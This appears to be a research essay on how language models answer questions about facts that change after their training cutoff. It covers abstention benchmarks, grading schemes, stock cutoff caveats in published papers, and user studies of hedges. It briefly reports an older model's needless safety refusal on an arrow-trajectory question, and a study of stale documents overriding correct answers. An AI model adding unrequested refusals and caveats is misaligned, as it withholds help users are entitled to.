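Prompting increased abstention by more than searching had reduced it. For six of the models, an instruction that the question might be unanswerable raised the share of correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.5 points. The instruction also lowered the cost.

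### Searching whenever in doubt

Searching raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 points on answerable questions and lowered it by an average of 7.0 points on unanswerable ones. At those rates, it lowers total accuracy only if more than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, and the share is presumably much smaller in ordinary use, so telling a model to search whenever it is in doubt would probably still raise total accuracy. The threshold is lower if inventing an answer is worse than missing one, because this calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

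Xie and colleagues left out stale questions because they assumed that a model with search has up-to-date information. Their findings about lost abstention therefore concern questions that searching can't resolve, rather than ones it can, such as who the finance minister of X is.

They also removed a question that shows the difference, which asked when the character JJ died in the television series *Outer Banks*. Its source dataset had labelled it unanswerable because JJ was still alive in the series. Later episodes could make the premise true, and an older model could then detect the change only by searching.

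Another comparison suggests that few of the answerable questions depended on recent facts. When the researchers replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, average accuracy on these questions fell only from 71.4% to 71.1%. It would surely have fallen further if the set had been full of questions about current ministers and prices. The experiment is good evidence about unnecessary searching, but it doesn't measure how much a search helps when a fact has changed.

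For changeable facts, "in doubt" is the weaker part of the rule, because a model can have high confidence in an outdated name and so not search. In the experiment by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98% to 99% of the news questions with a time cue but didn't search on roughly one in five of those without one. The leaked Opus 4.7 prompt has a safer rule, which is to search for any present-day fact regardless of the model's confidence.

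A search can also make an answer worse if it finds an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines how outdated documents override a model's correct answers. A reply based on a search therefore also needs a date, preferably the date of the source and not just of the search.

### How graders treat a dated claim

None of these scoring methods has a clear place for a dated claim. The table applies three of them to the five replies in the invented case, where the model's knowledge ends in June 2025 and B later replaces A as finance minister:

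- The abstention judge expects the model to abstain, because the answer has changed.
- The training reward assumes that the model has read a passage ending in June 2025, so the correct reply is "No Answer".
- The answer judge, which Xie and colleagues use for answerable questions, compares the reply with the reference answer, B.

| Reply | Abstention judge | Training reward | Answer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
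| "The finance minister is A." | Fail | 0 | Incorrect |
| "In June 2025 the finance minister was A." | Unclear | 0 | Unclear |
| "The finance minister is A, but this may have changed since my training." | Pass | 0 | Incorrect |
| "I don't know who holds the office now." | Pass | 1, if worded as "No Answer" | Not attempted |
| "The finance minister is B, according to the ministry's website today." | Fail | 0 | Correct |

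The abstention judge gives the caveated answer and "I don't know" the same mark, although only the caveated answer contains a name. It would also fail the correct answer, B, because its instructions are written for a model without search. The answer judge grades hedged and confident wrong answers the same, while OpenAI ranks the confident ones lower.

The dated claim is hard to place in either scheme. It has no explicit disclaimer, so the abstention judge could count it as a direct answer or treat the date as a sufficient warning. The answer judge marks a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the reference and as not attempted if it only lacks the needed information. "In June 2025 the finance minister was A" doesn't contradict the reference answer B, so a strict judge should mark it "not attempted", but a less careful one might mark it "incorrect" because the name is wrong.

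When Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge, the human annotators could label a reply as a full abstention, a partial one or neither, but the judge could only output yes or no. A more useful test would separately check whether the claim is true for the date it gives and whether the reader can tell that the answer may have changed since. It would also need evergreen questions, on which a date or caveat should count against the model.

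### Tests from late 2026

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares the share of facts that a model says it knows with its accuracy on them. The study gave GPT-5 and three other models four prompts for each of 2,226 facts. Some prompts declared a date, to test whether it changed the model's claims and answers. The comparison can reveal a model that denies knowledge it has, which an abstention score would count as caution. It doesn't measure whether the model puts the right date on an answer.

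*BlindToChange* (2026) tests whether models with search notice deaths and changes of office that happened after their cutoffs. Some questions are indirect, meaning the user doesn't ask whether anything has changed. The system prompt gives the model its cutoff and tells it to search for later information. Most of the replies the judge accepted for indirect questions still named the person concerned, typically with a note about the change. The test gives credit for an old name if the reply also reports what has happened since. A yes-or-no score for abstaining can't record this. The researchers found these replies the hardest to judge.

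*ViAdminShift* (2026) tests current frontier models without search. It asks about places affected by Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and records how often a model gives only the old unit. For units that the reform had absorbed, 12 of the 16 models did so in 89% to 100% of cases. The other four, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse-Glimmer, had rates between 6% and 70%. Their rates fell to between 0% and 38% when the system prompt gave a date after the reform.

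Many of the models that gave the old unit had learned about the reform in training, and could give the new unit when a question mentioned it. A caveat about the training cutoff would therefore have given the wrong reason for the error. Supplying today's date helped the four better models, but supplying a date before the reform made all 16 give the old unit in 80% to 100% of cases. A developer who leaves an old date in the system prompt could thus make a model's answers more outdated than its training data.

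## The stock caveat and what readers do with it

Early versions of ChatGPT often warned users with a phrase like "as of my last knowledge update". Such a warning is a *blanket caveat* if the chatbot adds it whether or not the answer is likely to have changed. The judge in AbstentionBench would give a model credit for almost any such warning, but the warning helps only if users read it and then check the answers that are likely to have changed.

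### The phrase in published papers

Some researchers have pasted the warning into their own papers along with the rest of a chatbot's answer. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) analysed the first 500 papers in Academ-AI, a collection of published papers that appear to contain undeclared chatbot text. Glynn searched Google Scholar for chatbot phrases such as "as an AI language model", added papers from a list kept by the website Retraction Watch, and read each passage to exclude innocent uses.

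Of the papers in which Glynn detected chatbot text, 245 (49%) mention the chatbot's cutoff or last update. About a fifth advise the reader to consult more recent or authoritative sources, and 32% contain "Certainly, here is" or a similar opening. Which papers Glynn found depended partly on the search phrases, so these percentages don't show how often chatbots gave the warning or how many papers contain chatbot text.

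One of the papers, a 2024 review of a possible Covid-19 treatment, says clinical data were limited "as of my last knowledge update in September 2023". The journal later published an erratum but left the sentence in place. A 2024 article on HIV in the journal *Medicine* tells readers three times to consult recent literature, and one of these passages dates the last update to January 2022.

The warning embarrasses the authors, but it helps readers of the Covid-19 review because it suggests that the claim about clinical data uses no information from after September 2023. Glynn points out that light proofreading would remove such phrases without necessarily catching deeper errors. If the warning were removed, the claim would have no date, and readers would assume it was current in 2024.

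Major publishers produced about 21% of the 500 papers, although their policies or journals require authors to declare AI use. Only 15 papers, or 3%, had been corrected or retracted when Glynn wrote. Authors, reviewers and editors can evidently all overlook a stock warning, or see it and leave it in. The collection can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out every paper in which somebody deleted the phrase.

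### A caveat on every answer, or only on some

The best reason to add caveats widely is that readers can't tell when an answer is out of date. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check results that look suspicious or contradict what they already know. If an answer names a former minister as the current one, a reader who missed the change will find it neither suspicious nor contrary to what they know.

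Models also misjudge what has changed, so they are unreliable at choosing which answers need a warning. Most models in *ViAdminShift* gave only the old administrative unit when the question didn't mention Vietnam's 2025 reform, and a person who types an old address is unlikely to mention it. A caveat on every answer would at least warn that person that the unit may be out of date.

An outdated answer with no caveat can do much more harm than a needless caveat, which takes a few seconds to read. For example, an exporter who relies on an old tariff rate may lose money on every sale.

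The main objection to putting a warning on every answer is that it doesn't show readers which answers to check. Suppose, in an invented example, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them about mutable facts, and that 40 of those 200 are out of date. A selective system adds a caveat only when it classifies the question as mutable, with 90% precision and 90% recall, roughly matching EG-E5's results on its own test questions. Assume it flags outdated answers at the same rate as other answers about mutable facts.

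| | No caveats | Blanket caveat | Selective caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a caveat | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Outdated answers with a caveat | 0 | 40 | 36 |
| Share of caveats that are deserved | – | 4% | 18% |
| Outdated answers without a caveat | 40 | 0 | 4 |

A reader who checks 50 answers at random would find about two outdated ones with the blanket caveat, the same as with no caveat at all. A reader who checks a random 50 of the 200 selectively marked answers would find about nine. Real readers would do better than chance in either case, because they know that ministers and prices change. They most need help with facts they wouldn't suspect, such as the limit on lead in workers' blood, and a classifier may well miss those too. If it caught only 60% of the outdated answers while still marking 200, just 12% of the marked answers would be outdated, and 16 outdated answers would go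 unmarked.

The costs can also be compared. Let a needless caveat cost one unit, and let a caveat on an outdated answer save $B$ units on average. A policy is better than no caveats if its savings exceed its costs:

$$\text{blanket: } 40B > 960, \qquad \text{selective: } 36B > 164$$

The blanket caveat is therefore worthwhile if $B$ is above 24, and the selective one if $B$ is above about 4.6. Switching from selective to blanket adds 800 caveats, only four of which are warranted, so the switch is worthwhile only if $4B > 796$, or $B$ is above 199.

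How strongly this result favors selective caveats depends on how much harm a needless caveat does. If the only harm is five seconds of reading, 199 needless caveats take about 17 minutes to read, and an outdated tax rate could easily waste more time than that. Reading time is therefore a weak argument against blanket caveats.

The calculation assumes that readers respond to the thousandth caveat as they did to the first. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on privacy and security warnings, in which repetition can make people pay less attention. If most readers have learned to skip the caveat, $B$ shrinks for every answer, including the 40 that need it.

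Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, recommend against vague, repeated warnings. They showed people sample notices and let them highlight the phrases they liked or disliked. About four people liked "Verify the results" for each one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes." Since 70% of respondents already thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, they learned little from the second phrase. One respondent wanted to know which categories of answer are more reliable, which a selective caveat roughly indicates.

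Still, a ratio of 1.5 means more people liked the general warning than disliked it. The exercise measured what people like to read, which may differ from what makes them check. Kelley and colleagues add that new users may need reminders more often than regular ones.

A better classifier would not improve the selective caveat much. Even one that identified mutable facts perfectly would mark 200 answers, of which only 40 (20%) are out of date. Raising that share requires estimating how likely each fact is to have changed since the cutoff. If 100 of the mutable facts change quickly and account for 30 of the outdated answers, marking only those 100 answers would raise the share to 30% but leave ten outdated answers unmarked. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should mention its cutoff only when relevant leaves the model to decide which answers to mark.

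### What "I'm not sure, but" does to a reader

All of this assumes that readers act on the caveats they see. The most detailed experiment on this is in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In September 2023, 404 people in the United States each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. All but one group also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were wrong.

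One group saw the answers without any hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

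| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Neither kind eliminated overreliance, since people who never saw the AI's answers did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

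Part of the effect seems to have been general wariness. When the system gave a wrong answer *without* a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. This is one argument for frequent caveats, because a warning on one answer may make readers more careful with the next. But first-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although their general beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed.

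The system in the experiment was wrong half the time, so doubting it was far more useful than doubting a good chatbot would be. In an exploratory comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group, a first-person hedge raised readers' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the AI was right. For an impersonal hedge, the gain was about 15 points and the loss about 12.

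At those rates, a first-person hedge on every answer would raise readers' overall accuracy only if more than a quarter to a third of the answers were wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold would be about 43%. In the invented example, only 4% of all answers and 18% of the selectively marked ones are out of date, so hedging either every answer or only the marked ones would make readers slightly less accurate.

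That estimate is probably too pessimistic for temporal caveats. The figures are imprecise, and the comparison between groups shows no loss when the AI was right. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that a search engine could not readily answer, but someone who doubts a minister's name can look it up in a minute and will then usually keep a right answer.

The wording of a hedge makes a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study from the same year, lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

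| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in the part of the list that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. "This may have changed since my training" is unlike any of these openings because it expresses doubt about the present but not about the past, so it is hard to guess where it would rank.

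Links to sources may help more than a hedge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with 308 people, that supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. If a model names a former minister as the current one, a paragraph about that minister's policies would presumably make the error more convincing, while a link to the ministry's website would make it easier to catch.

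### Studies from 2026

More recent experiments have found smaller benefits. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers that were again wrong half the time. One group saw the model's uncertainty as a single score for the whole answer, another as a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third as shading on individual words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty.

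None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading on individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used these scores to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere. That would be a problem when a fact is outdated, because only an outside source can correct it.

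Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment, asking 5,151 people about answers to gardening, mathematics and medical questions. They compared plain answers with answers that showed confidence or sources in several ways. These indicators had a small effect on people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured only perceptions, so we don't know from it whether the indicators would lead anyone to check an answer.

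Interviews with eight chatbot users help explain why confidence is a poor substitute for a date. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer. Another thought that a percentage showed how closely the answer matched its source, but an answer can match its source perfectly and still be years out of date.

Elangovan and colleagues tested selective warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users installed a browser extension in which a second language model checked responses for problems such as overconfidence and invented details. The extension recorded its warnings silently in the first week and displayed them in the second. The warnings were not very selective, since the extension flagged 44% of the responses in the second week.

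Of the 45 participants, 44 said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed less. They questioned the chatbot's answer or asked for a source in 8.7% of their next messages after a hidden warning and 10.8% after a visible one, a difference that was not statistically significant across participants. This measure misses anyone who checked with a search engine instead, but participants also reported checking no more often in the second week than in the first. The study had no separate control group, and participants were paid to rate the warnings, so they probably noticed them more than ordinary users would.

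One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This is a drawback of selective caveats that the invented example leaves out. In that example, the four outdated answers without a caveat might mislead more readers than if the chatbot never gave warnings, because readers would take the missing caveat as a sign that the answer was current.

### Whether anyone has tested caveats about dates

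None of these experiments isolated a temporal caveat. Elangovan and colleagues sorted problems into fourteen named categories, none of which was outdated information. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one study that tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students and another that tested disclaimers on problems from a law school admission exam, but both concern errors in general.

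*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) reports a user study in which some answers came with a notice about their limitations. One possible notice warned that the source might be outdated, but it served as an example of an irrelevant notice, for answers whose actual problem was a controversial topic. The results therefore can't show what effect the warning would have where it was relevant.

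A date could help readers judge whether an answer is still correct, whereas a hedge like "I'm not sure" conveys only a degree of doubt. A reader who sees "in June 2025" and remembers an election that autumn can work out that the answer is probably wrong. Another can see that an answer about a ten-year-old treaty is unlikely to be out of date. An experiment could test this by giving people the same outdated and current answers with no caveat, a general caveat or a date, and recording which answers they check.

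### Fewer caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's most-used model and said the new version would give fewer unnecessary refusals and caveats. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) attributes the change to user feedback that the previous model was too cautious or preachy. On March 16, OpenAI also reduced teasers such as "If you want…", another kind of stock phrase.

The caveats in OpenAI's examples are not about dates. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it could not do for safety reasons, while GPT-5.3 Instant asked for the bow's draw weight and the distance.

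Another example does involve outdated information, but the old model gave no caveat. A user asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which OpenAI says came from the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's with the Los Angeles Dodgers. The old model attached the user's date to the wrong event, so its answer looked like a carefully dated claim. A warning about its cutoff might have alerted the reader, but using the web properly was a better remedy.

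OpenAI reports that the new model also hallucinated less than earlier ones:

| Test | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and other high-stakes subjects | 26.8% fewer | 19.7% fewer |
| Conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | 22.5% fewer | 9.6% fewer |

These figures show that a model can give fewer caveats and make fewer errors at the same time, but OpenAI changed much else in the same update, so they don't establish that removing caveats was harmless. OpenAI reports the figures as relative reductions, without the underlying rates, and doesn't specify whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination. The second test probably makes any new model look somewhat better than it is, because it consists of conversations in which earlier models had already made errors.

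The model's results on health questions are more mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), its score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. Its answers were slightly longer on average despite the cut in caveats. It improved by 4 points at hedging when uncertainty could not be resolved, but did 10 points worse at asking for relevant details before referring someone elsewhere for care.

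The improvement in hedging suggests that a developer can remove needless caveats and keep the useful ones. But it is weak evidence about caveats for outdated facts, because a search can usually settle whether a fact is outdated. OpenAI could test these caveats directly by turning off search, asking both models about facts that changed after their cutoffs, and counting how often each gives the old answer without a date or a warning.
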